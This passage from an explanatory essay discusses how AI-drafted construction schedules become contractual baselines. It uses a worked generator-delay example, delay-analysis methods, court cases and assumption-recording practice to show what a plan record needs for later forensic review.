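# Designing AI-generated plans that can be audited when they later serve as accountability baselines

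## How an AI-generated plan becomes an accountability baseline

In project management, a baseline is the approved version of a plan, against which people later measure performance. If a building opens a month after the date in the baseline, the customer and the contractor will use that document to argue over who should pay for the delay. Human planners have written most baselines so far, but AI planners are now taking over some of the drafting. These are AI systems that produce a plan, which sets out the tasks, their order, their durations and the resources they need.

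A team uses a plan to organise its work. In a forensic review, a reviewer examines the same plan after the event to help establish what happened, why, and who is answerable. The reviewer needs to know where the figures came from and what the planner considered and rejected, which is possible only if somebody kept that information. The plan record is everything people keep with a plan so that others can later examine how it was made. Much of the experience with forensic reviews comes from construction, where the plan is usually a schedule, a network of linked tasks with dates, and where the parties to late projects have long used schedules as evidence.

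### Plan, forecast, target and baseline

A finish date can belong to a plan, a forecast, a target or a baseline, and readers can't tell which from the date alone. A forecast predicts a result as accurately as the available information allows. A target is a result somebody wants, whether or not any sequence of work leads to it. A plan is a course of action: if these people do these tasks in this order, the work should end on a certain day. The online textbook chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals* (OTexts) draws much the same distinction and notes that businesses frequently confuse the three.

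Agreement distinguishes a baseline from other plans. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a guide to assessing project schedules (GAO, 2015). One part of the guide, *Baseline and Current Schedules*, describes the baseline as the original configuration of the plan, on which all the stakeholders have agreed. The baseline includes dates, the original estimates of work, the assignment of resources and the slack in each part of the network. GAO separates it from the current schedule, which planners update with actual progress and which therefore contains the latest forecast. A well-run project has both, and only the current schedule changes from month to month.

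### A project with five tasks

In a hypothetical project, a contractor prepares a site in 20 days and then builds a structure in 60. Meanwhile, it procures a generator, for which the AI planner allows 70 days. Electrical installation takes 40 days and needs both the finished structure and the generator. Commissioning, in which the contractor tests the systems and puts them into service, takes the last 20 days.

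A planner finds the finish date by working forward from day 0, scheduling each task to start as soon as all its predecessors have ended. The structure is ready on day 20 + 60 = 80 and the generator on day 70, so electrical installation, which needs both, starts on day 80. It ends on day 120, and commissioning ends on day 140.

GAO's *Ten Best Practices* defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. Its length sets the earliest finish date. Here it runs through site preparation, structure, electrical installation and commissioning, which take 140 days (20 + 60 + 40 + 20). The chain that begins with the generator takes only 130 days (70 + 40 + 20).

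Float is the time a task can slip without moving the finish date. A planner finds it by working backward from that date. To finish on day 140, commissioning must start by day 120 and electrical installation by day 80, so the generator has to be on site by then. The plan schedules its delivery for day 70, which leaves procurement 10 days of float. Tasks on the critical path have no float.

| Task | Planned duration | Planned start and finish | Float | Actual start and finish |
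|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site preparation | 20 days | day 0 to 20 | 0 | day 10 to 30 |
| Structure | 60 days | day 20 to 80 | 0 | day 30 to 90 |
| Generator procurement | 70 days | day 0 to 70 | 10 days | day 0 to 110 |
| Electrical installation | 40 days | day 80 to 120 | 0 | day 110 to 150 |
| Commissioning | 20 days | day 120 to 140 | 0 | day 150 to 170 |

The last column is the as-built record, which shows when the work was actually done. The customer handed over the site 10 days late, which pushed completion of the structure to day 90. The generator arrived on day 110. Every other task took as long as planned, and the work finished on day 170, 30 days after the baseline date.

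The AI planner took its 70 days for the generator from a historical average, although the tender file, the bundle of documents behind the contractor's bid, contained a supplier's quotation of 110 days. With 110 days, the same network gives a finish on day 110 + 40 + 20 = 170 from the outset, which is when the project did finish. The critical path then begins with the generator, and site preparation and structure have 30 days of float instead of none. The customer's late handover uses a third of that float without delaying the finish, whereas in the original plan it delays a task that has no float.

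This does not prove that the 70 days was wrong at the time, since the planner may have had another supplier in mind or reason to think the quotation was padded. But nobody can tell from the figure alone whether the planner considered the quotation and rejected it or never considered it.

### From working plan to measure

A plan usually becomes a baseline early, when the contract is signed. Cardoso, Borowiec and colleagues (2025) describe the sequence in *Using AI to generate and iterate schedules based on scope documents*, from the point of view of their employer, nPlan, which sells AI tools for construction planning. A contractor draws up a schedule for its tender, and the schedule the parties agree on during tendering and contract award becomes the baseline. It then informs progress reports, delay claims and milestone payments. On its current product page, *Schedule Studio*, nPlan tells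 bidders that the tender schedule "becomes the baseline every future claim is measured against" and that they rarely have long to build it.

A bid team in a hurry may enter 70 days for a generator as a reasonable placeholder, intending to revisit it. Once both sides have signed, that placeholder determines which tasks have float. The people who could explain it may also have left. Cardoso and colleagues put the life of a project team at roughly two to four years, and note that a claims process after completion can take many more. Missing reasons are therefore a familiar problem with human planners too. An AI planner could in principle do better, since it can record its grounds for each figure when it chooses it, with little extra effort.

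Public programmes outside construction go through the same change. GAO's *The Change Process* reports on a federal bureau that baselined its master schedule in May 2008. After that, a team of senior managers had to approve every alteration, and they approved about 300. Even correcting a known error, such as a wrong link between two activities, required their approval. GAO counts this in the bureau's favour because it protected the integrity of the schedule. It also means that a mistake in the baseline remains part of the measure until someone with authority agrees to remove it.

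### How AI systems draft schedules

Schedule Studio, the tool that Cardoso and colleagues describe, starts with the documents a customer issues before work begins, such as a request for proposals. Models that process both text and images extract the facts that bear on the schedule. The paper's example is a request for proposals for an Interstate highway upgrade, which runs to several hundred pages and includes tables, pictures and tick boxes. A language model then summarizes the project in a few sentences, and the system includes that summary in every later call to the model. Next, the system generates a work breakdown structure, a tree that divides the project into phases, packages and single activities. From the lowest level of the tree, it determines which activities must follow others and which can run in parallel. It also has to give each activity a duration. A first draft of the schedule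 takes about ten minutes.

Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the 2025 version. It didn't account for limited resources, so it could schedule two tasks at the same time without checking whether crews were available for both. It produced more detail for the paperwork at the start and end of a project than for the engineering in between, possibly because the underlying models had learned from more text of that kind. Its task durations also needed more work. The most serious gap for a later reviewer is that the paper left to future research how to capture and present the AI's assumptions, which the plan treats as true without having established them.

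Suppose the generator quotation had gone through a pipeline of this kind. The extraction step might have missed the 110 days, or it might have extracted them and the step that sets durations might have used an average from past projects instead. The schedule would show 70 days in both cases, so a reviewer would need the intermediate results (the list of extracted facts and the summary) to tell which step failed.

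Since the paper, nPlan has updated the product and now advertises a model trained on more than 780,000 real schedules. The model can generate up to 8,000 activities, with a stated reason for each duration. Before export, an integrity check looks for missing links, negative float, long durations and problems with date constraints. Such checks are useful but would not have helped with the generator, whose 70-day duration was too short. The generator is linked to electrical installation and has positive float, and a long-duration check might conceivably flag the 70 days as too long.

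*How to turn a scope document into a schedule*, which MccGwire wrote on nPlan's behalf, explains that the user can correct the work breakdown structure and set the milestones before the system generates anything, and can edit activities afterwards. MccGwire calls the generated schedule "the first 80%". The user can also upload the schedule of a similar past project to guide the durations, so an average like the 70 days might rest on either of two different kinds of evidence, the contractor's own history or the vendor's data.

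Research from outside nPlan also suggests that an AI planner's output depends heavily on its input. In *CONSTRUCTA*, Zhang and Yang (2025) hid some of the values in an expert's schedule of 4,340 activities for semiconductor plants and had GPT-4o predict them. On start and finish dates, the model scored 8.4% when its only context was random rows of the schedule. The score rose to 37.3% with related activities, reference material and a second model trained on expert preferences. GPT-4o is now old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the size of the gain still suggests that context matters. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) gave thirteen models 1,132 scheduling problems, including job-shop scheduling and nurse rosters, in varied wordings. The models did not reliably behave the same way when only the wording of a problem changed. A reviewer who wants to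 rerun an AI planner would therefore need the exact text it received rather than a paraphrase.

### How far contractors use them

Contractors use AI widely but, as far as existing counts show, rather little for scheduling. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026), in *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, analysed 1,883 responses from construction professionals worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. About two-thirds used AI in some part of their work, mostly in early pilots (39%), while 19% used it regularly in specific processes and about 4% reported widespread or full integration. The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC) surveyed its members in late 2025 and reported in *Dampened Expectations* (2026) that 61% of firms use AI or plan to invest more in it. AGC lists office work, estimating and design among the uses but gives no separate figure for scheduling.

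Dodge Construction Network's *AI for Contractors* (2026) reports a survey of 235 US contractors, conducted in September and October 2025 and sponsored by a construction software firm. Among those in project management roles, 38% knew that AI functions for managing schedules were on the market, and 7% said their company used them. The share that drafts whole schedules with AI was presumably smaller, because managing a schedule is a broader activity than generating one. Asked what would strongly influence their future choice of AI tools, 68% named the ability to understand how the AI reached its conclusions, more than named data security or return on investment.

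These figures are about a year old, and practice is changing. In 2025, Cardoso and colleagues expected at least two more years to pass before anyone delivered a real project with a schedule that AI had first drafted or kept up to date. By August 2026, *Shaping Generative Scheduling* (El-Ayoubie, 2026) was describing tests on live projects at the contractor Skanska, where El-Ayoubie directs scheduling for civil works on the US West Coast. Skanska uploads plans, specifications and calendar constraints, and its schedulers treat the output as a draft to review. El-Ayoubie is enthusiastic, and Skanska works with the developers of such tools, but he still worries about reliance on "outputs nobody on the team can understand or defend". None of the surveys counts approved baselines that began as an AI draft, so it is unknown how many exist.

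### What the Project Management Institute asks

The Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body for project managers, issued *The Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Portfolio, Program and Project Management* (2026) on 9 June 2026. PMI (2026) presented it as the first global standard of its kind, with human oversight at every stage. It sets out eight principles and five areas of practice, and covers how teams should review AI outputs, which outputs they should escalate and when they should accept or override a recommendation. Under the standard, teams should also take account of audits and contractual obligations. Pirozzi, who contributed to the standard, writes in *On the First Global Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Project Management* (2026) that a whole section covers legal and ethical matters, including accountability and data governance. He thinks the standard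 closes a governance gap.

PMI's position, set out by its director of AI engagement in *The New AI Standard* (Walch, 2026), is that AI can inform decisions but people remain accountable for the consequences. Walch argues that checking an output only when it looks odd is not enough. She says an organisation should decide in advance when a human must make a judgement, where uncertain outputs go and who answers for each decision.

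In the generator example, then, whoever approved the baseline answers for the 70 days. That is reasonable, but approvers can judge only what they can see, and a bare 70 in a column of durations does not show them that there is a quotation elsewhere in the file. PMI's public account of the standard covers roles and review, but not what an AI planner should record beside an estimate. *Hyperscale Data Center Construction* (2026), published in ThinkSet Magazine, comes closer to that level of detail. The magazine belongs to a consultancy that works on construction disputes, and the article describes AI-generated schedules as "models, not guarantees". For projects in which the customer reimburses the contractor's costs and may audit them, it recommends that organisations document assumptions, preserve inputs and make clear who has authority to approve.

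Loring (2026), a lawyer who advises construction firms on AI, observes that most construction contracts do not settle who bears the loss when an AI tool makes an error, whether the cause was the vendor's algorithm, poor staff training or bad input data. He also warns that if a contractor's AI system flags a problem and a supervisor overrides the warning without writing down why, the other side may later argue that the contractor knew of the risk. The customer could make a similar argument about the generator quotation, because the contractor had the figure of 110 days in its own tender file when it put forward 70.

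## How delay analysts and courts test a baseline

The contractor in the generator example finished 30 days after the baseline date, and one side has to bear the cost of those days. Construction contracts usually set a completion date and a daily amount, called liquidated damages, that the contractor owes the customer for finishing late. If the customer caused some of the delay, the contractor can ask for an extension of time, which sets a later completion date and cancels the damages for the days in between. Suppose the contract completion date is day 140, as in the baseline. The customer handed over the site 10 days late, so the contractor asks for a 10-day extension.

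A late handover doesn't earn an extension by itself, because it may not have delayed completion. Under the Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a standard British reference, the contractor gets an extension only if the customer's delay uses up the float on the path it affects and lengthens the critical path, unless the contract provides otherwise. The protocol gives neither side exclusive use of the float, though contractors sometimes argue that they own it because they put it in the plan for their own protection, and customers tend to say it belongs to the project.

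The contractor's 10 days therefore depend on which tasks were critical, and that depends on the plan.

### Six methods of delay analysis

The Society of Construction Law describes six common methods of delay analysis. Analysts can apply all six to the generator example, but the results differ.

In an impacted as-planned analysis, the analyst inserts the delay into the baseline as an extra task and recalculates the finish date. Here the analyst adds a 10-day task, waiting for the site, before site preparation. The structure is then ready on day 90 and the generator arrives on day 70, so electrical installation starts on day 90 and the project finishes on day 90 + 40 + 20 = 150, which gives the contractor a 10-day extension. If the baseline allows 110 days for the generator, the project finishes on day 170 with or without the extra task, and the contractor gets no extension. The method is simple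 and cheap, but it does not account for what happened after the plan was signed.

A time impact analysis works the same way, except that the analyst first updates the schedule with progress up to the time of the delay. The late handover came at the start, so there is little progress to add. The contractor gains 10 days if the generator was still listed at 70 days in the update, and none if somebody had by then entered the supplier's 110. The society recommends this method while work is still going on, because it does not want the parties to wait and see how a delay turns out.

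For a time slice windows analysis, the analyst needs a series of updated schedules, usually monthly. In each slice, the analyst identifies the critical path, measures how far the forecast finish has moved, and searches the project records for the cause. Suppose the contractor updated its schedule on days 30, 60 and 90 and learned of the generator's true delivery date only after day 60. By day 30, the forecast finish had moved from day 140 to day 150 because of the late handover. It was still day 150 in the day 60 update, but moved to day 170 in the day 90 update because of the generator's delivery date. The customer would then be responsible for 10 days of delay and the contractor for 20.

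Analysts use an as-planned versus as-built windows analysis when there are too few schedule updates or when they doubt the schedules. They use practical reasoning to decide which work was critical in each period, write down why, and compare that work's actual dates with the baseline. If the analyst treats the structure as critical until its completion, the first window shows 10 days of delay, because the structure was finished on day 90 instead of day 80. Electrical installation then started on day 110 instead of day 80, a total delay of 30 days, so the second window adds 20.

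The retrospective longest path analysis traces the longest continuous chain of work backwards from the actual finish. Here the chain runs from day 170 back through commissioning, electrical installation and the generator to day 0. Site preparation and the structure are not on it. The analysis therefore attributes all 30 days to the generator, and the contractor gains nothing, even against a baseline that shows 70 days. The method is weak at detecting whether the critical path switched during the work.

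In a collapsed as-built analysis, the analyst builds a linked model of what happened instead of starting from a baseline, then removes a delay to see how much earlier the project would have finished. Without the late handover, the structure is ready on day 80, but the generator still arrives on day 110, so the finish stays at day 170. If the analyst instead removes the 40 days by which the generator missed its planned date, the finish moves only to day 150, because electrical installation then has to wait for the structure. The society considers it a limitation that the finish date can't move earlier than the next-longest path allows. The 40 days are also measured against the baseline, so this calculation still depends on it.

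| Method | Point of view for the critical path | Days gained, 70-day baseline | Days gained, 110-day baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impacted as-planned | start of the project | 10 | 0 |
| Time impact | time of the delay | 10 | 0 |
| Time slice windows | during the work | 10 | 0 |
| As-planned versus as-built windows | during the work | 10 | 0 |
| Retrospective longest path | end of the project | 0 | 0 |
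| Collapsed as-built | end of the project | 0 | 0 |

The first column of results assumes that the updates kept showing 70 days until after day 60. Every method gives the same answer when the baseline has 110 days, but with 70 days the choice of method alone changes the damages by 10 days, and each side can be expected to prefer the method that suits it. The Society of Construction Law therefore advises the parties to agree on a method before either does much analysis. The first edition of its protocol had a preferred method, but the second has none for analyses after the event and instead lists factors to consider, including the contract, the value of the dispute and the quality of the records. It does note that, once the work is over, methods that start from the delay and look for its causes are generally thought more reliable because they consider every possible cause.

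### Modelling a delay and observing it

*Forensic Schedule Analysis* (Hoshino, Livengood and Carson, 2011) instead divides the methods into those that model a delay and those that observe it. Modeling means adding tasks to a schedule, or removing them, and comparing the results before and after. In an observational method, the analyst reads the schedules and the as-built record without changing them to simulate anything. Impacted as-planned, time impact and collapsed as-built analyses are modeling methods, and the other three are, at least in principle, observational.

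Some practitioners distrust the models. Rossetti, a delay expert, argues in ENR's *Forensic Scheduling's Groundhog Day* (2023) that inserting delays afterwards produces a hypothetical schedule, which fails as evidence wherever it departs from what happened. He thinks even less of the collapsed as-built method because the analyst has to rewrite the links between tasks after the fact. These complaints are fair, but observational methods have a weakness too. In the generator example, both observational windows methods give the contractor its 10 days only because somebody entered 70 in the plan. The collapsed as-built method, which Rossetti rejects, gives the same result as the longest path method, which is observational.

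The as-built record establishes that the structure was complete on day 90 and electrical installation started on day 110. The 20 days in between were spent waiting for a generator. No method attributes them to the customer, so the dispute is over the other 10 days.

The record alone can't settle those questions, because they depend partly on what people expected at the time. Hoshino and colleagues treat what the participants thought was critical as no less important than what actually was, since the participants based their decisions on it. A contractor might say that it stopped pressing the supplier once it knew the structure would be late. Analysts call this pacing, and the Society of Construction Law recommends that a contractor who plans to do this tell the customer and explain why. Without such a notice, and with a 110-day quotation in its own tender file, the contractor would have trouble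 persuading anyone that it could have had the generator sooner.

### The AACE checks

Hoshino and colleagues wrote their guide for AACE International, an association of cost engineers, which publishes it as Recommended Practice 29R-03. The 2011 revision seems to be the latest. AACE posted draft sections of an update for comment in 2023, but its sample of the guide was still dated 2011 in April 2024. The American Society of Civil Engineers has been working on a separate standard, ASCE 67, and invited public comments on it around the start of 2025, according to *AACE Expert Panel Discussion and ASCE 67 Public Comment Period* (2024).

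Section 2.1 of the AACE guide deals with the baseline. An analyst who follows it works through eleven points:

1. Use the earliest plan that conforms to the contract, or explain why not. (Parties often disagree about which version that is.)
2. Check that the schedule has enough detail for the analysis.
3. Check that the data date, up to which a schedule records progress, is no later than the customer's notice to proceed, and that the schedule contains no later progress.
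4. Find at least one continuous critical path from the first activity to the last.
5. Check that every activity has a predecessor and a successor, apart from the start and finish milestones.
6. Check that the schedule covers the full scope of the contract.
7. Investigate any milestone date that violates the contract, and document the basis for it.
8. Do the same for anything else in the schedule that violates the contract.
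9. Document and justify every change made to repair the baseline.
10. Check that the calendars match the working-day restrictions in force when the contractor prepared the baseline.
11. Document and explain the software settings.

A stricter set of checks adds, among other things, that no activity should account for more than 5% of the contract price, that each responsible party should have its own activities, and that the analyst should replace imposed dates with links between tasks wherever those dates control the schedule. Guidance for projects that have lost their baseline says the analyst can take an early update and remove the progress, but should then restore the durations people thought reasonable at the outset rather than use the actual ones.

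The generator plan could pass all eleven points, because nothing in the list requires the analyst to compare the 70 days with a quotation.

This is deliberate, because Hoshino and colleagues want to establish whether an analyst can calculate with the schedule, which they call functional utility and distinguish from whether the schedule is reasonable. If the project could be built as scheduled and still comply with the contract, the analyst should not make subjective changes to improve the schedule. Comparing durations with quantities of work, for instance, is probably outside the check. An analyst who only observes may just note the faults, while one who models may correct them but must document each correction and stay as close as possible to the plan's original intent.

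This restraint guards against manipulation. The guide states that every method is open to manipulation because every method involves judgement, and the analyst normally works for one of the parties. If analysts could replace any duration they thought optimistic, the contractor's analyst would find optimistic figures in one part of the network and the customer's analyst in another, and delay would no longer be measured against the plan the parties agreed on.

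### Castle Trustee and the realistic plan

Mrs Justice Jefford took a stricter view in *Castle Trustee Limited v Bombay Palace Restaurant Limited* (2018), an English case that arose from the refurbishment of a London building with flats above an Indian restaurant. The restaurant agreed to close during the work in return for £100,000 plus £40,000 a week. It stayed closed for longer than planned, and each side blamed the other. In *How to Prove Your Case* (2020), Lazur, who appeared for the restaurant, reports that the developer's side claimed £1.1 million for 52 items of additional work, as well as an 18.5-week extension that would have saved it about £730,000 in closure compensation.

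The developer's delay expert assumed that the work should reasonably have taken four weeks. According to *Another Expert Horror Story* (2018), a note on the judgment by the law firm Clifford Chance, he had no baseline to support this and had not reviewed a schedule from the time of the work that showed ten weeks. The judge concluded that his report was not expert evidence at all. She said he should have established a baseline, which includes verifying that the plan was "realistic and achievable", since otherwise there is nothing from which to assess the effect of a delay. She added that if the plan in use was unrealistic, an expert may properly construct a credible one that shows "what could have been done (rather than the recorded intent)".

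An analyst following either the AACE guide or the judgment would reject a plan that nobody could build. The two tests differ on plans that are possible but unrealistic, like the generator's. If any supplier could have delivered in 70 days, an analyst following the guide would leave that figure alone, unless the purpose of the investigation was to judge whether the baseline was reasonable. An analyst following the judgment would have to ask whether this contractor, with a quotation of 110 days on file, could realistically have expected delivery in 70.

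The Society of Construction Law tells analysts to confirm that durations and sequences are "reasonable, realistic and achievable" when they use time slice analysis or either of the two methods that insert a delay into a schedule. Analysts need to do this even if the customer has approved the baseline. HKA's *Factors that undermine a Baseline Programme from its use as a tool* (2024), an article from a consultancy that works on construction disputes, cites a 1984 US decision for the point that a tribunal may reject even an approved baseline if it is too defective to measure a delay. However, Clifford Chance point out that in many construction contracts both parties acknowledge that the baseline is achievable and realistic, which makes it much harder to question the plan later.

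The judge's requirement seems better for a duration that decides the outcome, because a comparison with a plan that could never have worked measures the planner's optimism along with the delay. AACE's warning still applies to the hundreds of other durations in a real schedule, where a correction would not change the result but would make the analyst appear to have tidied the schedule. In the generator example, only one duration needs closer scrutiny, and an analyst can find it by changing the durations one at a time and checking whether the contractor's 10 days remain.

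### How baselines have failed in court

HKA collect several decisions in which the baseline itself was the problem. In *C.H. Leavell & Co.* (1970), before a US board of contract appeals, the baseline allowed 285 days for mechanical and electrical work that the government then delayed. The government argued that 120 days would have been reasonable, which would have given the work plenty of float and made the delay non-critical. The contractor replied that preparing the schedule was its job, that the contract did not prescribe durations and that the government had approved the plan. The board settled on a figure between the two.

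HKA concludes that a party can't insist on a wrong duration just because it is in an approved baseline. It applies the same reasoning to durations that are too short, which is the relevant case for an AI plan generator. If a plan allows one week to excavate 20,000 cubic metres of rock, and site conditions make that impossible, the analyst should correct the duration before working out how another 10,000 cubic metres of unforeseen rock affected the project.

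In the Scottish case *City Inn v Shepherd Construction* (2008), one party's expert conceded in cross-examination that two activities should have been linked by their starts rather than their finishes, and that this could take one of them off the critical path. Lord Drummond Young accepted that an error in a single link can invalidate a whole programme (the British term for a schedule), and that several errors almost inevitably will. The AACE checks would catch a missing link, but a link of the wrong type still connects both activities, so only someone who knows how the work fits together will notice it.

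*Neal & Co. v United States* (1996) concerned 30 houses on a hillside. The contractor planned to build them like an assembly line, with the foundation crew moving from house to house and the framers following directly behind. The schedule left out the crews, so the software calculated that framing could wait until very late in the project and showed a large amount of float for work the contractor intended to do right away. The court found that the schedule had never become a useful planning tool. The 2025 version of nPlan's drafting tool also left out crews.

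In *Van Oord v Allseas* (2015), the claimants measured their losses on a pipeline against a planned rate of ten welds a day. The rate did not distinguish automatic welds from manual ones, which are much slower, and Mr Justice Coulson called the baseline "meaningless" to that extent. An average from past projects can have the same fault. If the 70 days for the generator averages small off-the-shelf units and large custom-built ones, it may be wrong for both.

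### Four highway projects

Court cases are a poor guide to how common such defects are, because sound baselines give the parties less to dispute. Jamal, Abdelaty and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary baselines in *Assessment of construction baseline schedule quality in transportation projects*. They rebuilt the as-built schedules of four projects from one US state highway agency, worth $23.43 million in total, using site staff's daily reports. They then scored each baseline against 17 common metrics and seven of GAO's recommended scheduling practices.

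| Project | Planned days | Actual days | Metrics missed, of 17 | GAO practices met, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 76 | 137 | 6 | 1 |
| II | 52 | 120 | 4 | 5 |
| III | 69 | 87 | 7 | 1 |
| IV | 52 | 87 | 7 | 4 |

The baselines missed between 24% and 41% of the metric thresholds and met between 14% and 71% of the GAO practices. None of them assigned resources to all its activities, the same defect as in *Neal*. The baseline for Project I listed nine activities, and the daily reports showed eight more, which added 22 days.

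Project II had the best schedule on both scales but also the longest delay, at 68 days. All four baselines also met the GAO practice on setting durations, but when Jamal and colleagues compared the plans with the outcomes, they found that the estimated durations were impractical. One of the metrics counts activities longer than 44 working days, so 70 days for a generator would count the same as 110.

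The researchers chose four projects from one agency, largely because their files were complete, so the sample can't establish a failure rate for the industry. The baseline also wasn't to blame for every late day, since some daily reports record snow, rain and, in one case, a sinkhole. Project II gives some reason to think that a schedule can satisfy most of these standards and still be unrealistic, which Jamal and colleagues suggest testing on a larger sample.

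### When the corrected plan misses the contract date

Suppose the analyst decides that the 70 days was unrealistic and changes it to 110. The corrected baseline finishes on day 170, although the contractor promised day 140. HKA thinks this correction isn't enough, because a baseline that finishes late no longer reflects what the contractor agreed to do. It thinks the contractor also has to bring the plan back to the contract date by changing the sequence or adding resources to shorten the later work.

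That would be difficult here, because with the generator arriving on day 110, electrical installation and commissioning would have to take 30 days in total instead of 60. If the contractor could halve them, the late handover would still cause no delay, because the structure would be ready on day 90, 20 days before the generator arrived. But if the contractor argues that it would have found another supplier who could deliver in 80 days, the plan again finishes on day 140, now with both chains critical. The late handover then moves the finish to day 150, and the contractor regains its 10 days. Both repairs satisfy HKA's condition, so the result depends on which one the contractor can show was realistic.

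The other course is to leave the corrected finish at day 170 and treat the 30 days as the contractor's own delay. The Society of Construction Law discusses a similar case, in which a contractor is already going to finish five weeks late, on 25 February instead of 21 January, when the customer orders extra work that would by itself have delayed completion from 1 to 14 February. On one view, both are causes of delay during those two weeks, and the customer can't collect damages for them. Older English appeal decisions may support this view. On the other view, the extra work caused no delay, because the project was already going to finish later than 14 February. The society recommends the second view, and recent decisions of lower English courts also take it, but the society warns that it would have to reconsider if an appeal court disagreed.

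For the generator, the contractor avoids damages for days 140 to 150 under the first view but not under the second. So even an analyst who is sure of the 110 days can't promise the customer that the contractor will gain nothing, although that is the more likely result under current English practice.

A tribunal will want reasons for whichever correction an expert makes. In *RGB v Victory House* (2019), which HKA also describe, the claimant's expert had changed many links to repair a baseline. The adjudicator asked her to explain, for each added link, why she had chosen that successor and that type of link. He rejected the changes because they "had not been adequately explained and lacked rigour", and Mrs Justice Jefford agreed with him. An expert who replaces 70 with 110 can at least point to the quotation, but anyone defending the 70 needs an equally good reason. If the AI planner recorded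 no reason when it chose the figure, the contractor will have to construct one years later.

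## Assumptions: what they are and how to record them

The 70 days for the generator were an assumption, but in a schedule an assumption looks like any other figure. To record its assumptions, an AI planner first has to tell them apart from facts, estimates, constraints and software defaults, which is sometimes difficult.

### Facts, estimates, constraints and defaults

*Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes US joint military doctrine, which defines a fact as a statement known to be true, such as the verified location of a force. By that definition, it is a fact that the tender file contains a quotation of 110 days, since anyone can check the file. It is an assumption that the supplier will keep to 110 days. The historical average is harder to classify. It may be correct for past deliveries, but a planner who uses it assumes that this generator will arrive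 about as quickly as the earlier ones did.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US Army, gives a similar example. It classes "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as a judgement, although it looks like a fact, because it rests on indirect measurement. The report's definition of an assumption deliberately doesn't depend on whether the statement is true, so a planner can't keep a statement off the list of assumptions by insisting that it is true.

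An estimate is a judgement about a quantity, ideally with a range, such as "about 70 days, but possibly 110" for the generator's delivery. It becomes an assumption when the planner enters 70 in the network, because the software then treats delivery on day 70 as certain. However, the finish date depends only on the generator arriving by day 80, when the structure is ready. Delivery on day 76 would show that the estimate was wrong but would not change the finish date. The planner should therefore record both the 70-day estimate and the day 80 limit.

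A constraint is a limit that the planner has to respect, such as the contract completion date. The handover of the site on day 0 is an assumption, even if the contract obliges the customer to provide the site by then, because customers don't always do what a contract requires. This one was 10 days late. Dewar and colleagues would call the handover date a directed assumption, meaning one that someone else told the planner to make. A reviewer needs to know this because it would be unfair to blame the planner for relying on the customer's own date.

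A software default, a value that applies unless someone changes it, can affect the outcome even if nobody has thought about it. The generator example uses the same kind of day throughout. Suppose instead that the supplier had quoted 110 calendar days and the scheduling software counted only working days, five to the week. Since 110 calendar days contain about 79 working days, the generator would have arrived just in time. The calendar setting would then determine whether the quotation contradicted the plan.

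### What GAO requires in a basis document

Assumptions are usually recorded in the basis document, which explains and justifies the assumptions, settings and estimates behind a schedule. GAO's *Basis Document* lists the minimum contents for federal programmes. Six of its requirements relate most directly to assumptions, and the last column shows what each might reveal about a project like the one in the example.

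| Item | What GAO requires | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Definition and justification of anything left out | Customs clearance for the generator |
| Calendars | Every calendar, with reasons for holidays, shutdowns and shifts | A summer shutdown at the generator factory |
| Lags | Justification of each fixed wait between linked tasks | Time for concrete to cure |
| Date constraints | Justification of each imposed date | A forced start for electrical installation on day 80, which would hide a late generator |
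| Duration rationale | The basic approach to estimating key durations | Historical averages for purchased equipment |
| Software settings | Key options, including how the software calculates critical paths | The treatment of work that starts out of order |

The last of these can change a forecast considerably, even when the progress report is the same. Suppose the electricians had started work in the finished structure on day 90 without waiting for the generator, and had done 5 of their 40 days' work by day 95. Under a setting called retained logic, the software schedules the remaining 35 days after the generator arrives on day 110, which gives a finish on day 165. Under progress override, it ignores the unmet link and lets the work continue, which gives a finish on day 150, 15 days earlier.

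Reviewers can recover some settings even if nobody wrote them down. According to GAO's *Appendix VIII*, auditors should ask for the schedule as a software file, along with the program's name and version, and should not accept a PDF or slides.

AACE's Recommended Practice 38R-06, *Documenting the Schedule Basis*, is voluntary guidance from the association of cost engineers that also publishes the forensic guide. It covers many of the same topics, including scope, key assumptions, exclusions and the critical path. The resulting document, like GAO's version, describes the schedule as a whole.

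That is a weakness in the generator example. GAO wants a separate justification for each lag, date constraint and long near-term activity, with lags and constraints tied to the activities they affect. For other durations, it asks only how the key ones were estimated and how they relate to effort and resources. The auditors' questions in GAO's *Best Practice 10* cover much the same points. The generator's 70 days might count as long, but the contractor would then presumably explain why the task is not shorter, not why it is not longer. With 10 days of float, the generator might not count as a key activity. If it did, the contractor could write that it took procurement durations from historical averages. That would be true and would probably satisfy an auditor, but nobody would learn about the 110 days.

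GAO also has the programme office create the document after the baseline is approved, when planners may have to reconstruct their reasons from memory. An AI planner could write the entries along with the schedule, in a form that lets software check them against the schedule.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

Dewar and colleagues describe assumption-based planning, a method that starts from a finished plan and identifies the assumptions most likely to make it fail. They call an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" in a later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.

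The assumption that the generator will arrive by day 80 is both load-bearing and vulnerable. If delivery takes 110 days, the project finishes 30 days late, and the quotation makes that more than plausible. The assumption that site preparation will take 20 days is also load-bearing, since every extra day delays the finish, but it may not be very vulnerable on ordinary ground. A planner who looked only at the critical path would examine site preparation and skip the generator.

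Planners define signposts for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption is failing. In Dewar's example, a forecast of rain is the signpost for a plan to have dinner on a restaurant patio. Planners also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. The contractor could pay the supplier for faster delivery (shaping) or arrange to hire a temporary generator in case the permanent one is late (hedging).

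Signposts also help in a forensic review. If the plan record shows which event should have alerted the contractor and when, a reviewer can ask separately whether the assumption was reasonable at the start and whether the contractor reacted in time when the assumption began to fail.

### Which dates fall with the 70 days

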